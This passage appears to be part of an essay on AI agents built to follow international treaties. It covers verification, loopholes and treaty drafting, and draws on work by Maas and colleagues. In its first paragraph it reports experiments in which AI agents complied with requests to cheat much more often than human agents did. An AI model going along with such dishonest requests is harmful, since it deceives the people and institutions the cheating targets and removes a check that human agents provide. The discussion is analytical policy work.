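
Human officials restrain their governments in ways that software may not. Some refuse to do things they find wrong, some leak to the press, and many fear prosecution or sanctions. Maas and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who delegated tasks to AI agents behaved more dishonestly. They often prompted the agents to cheat without asking for it outright, and the AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

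One proposed remedy is to build AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless those would breach a designated treaty. If states could prove to one another that their agents worked this way, they would need fewer intrusive inspections. This would be hard to prove because a rival would want to examine how the agent was built and which version was in use, and governments are reluctant to reveal that about systems that do military or intelligence work. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, so a government might be able to avoid the restriction by giving the task to a private contractor.

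A treaty-following agent would still depend on how well the treaty was drafted. If its government ordered a training run above the limit and called it safety research, an agent that read the one-sentence exclusion literally could conclude that the order was lawful. Under the redrafted clause, it would have to refuse unless the run met the conditions in paragraph 3. The numbers in that clause are easy for an agent to apply, but "reasonable in relation to that risk" requires judgment. Maas and colleagues consider having agents use the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or giving each treaty its own interpretive rules and a body to settle disputes.

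Before signing, each delegation could also instruct its own agents to find every way of defeating the agreement without breaching it, and the negotiators could then compare the results. An agent reviewing the 1946 whaling convention would probably have flagged the words "thinks fit" in Article VIII within minutes.
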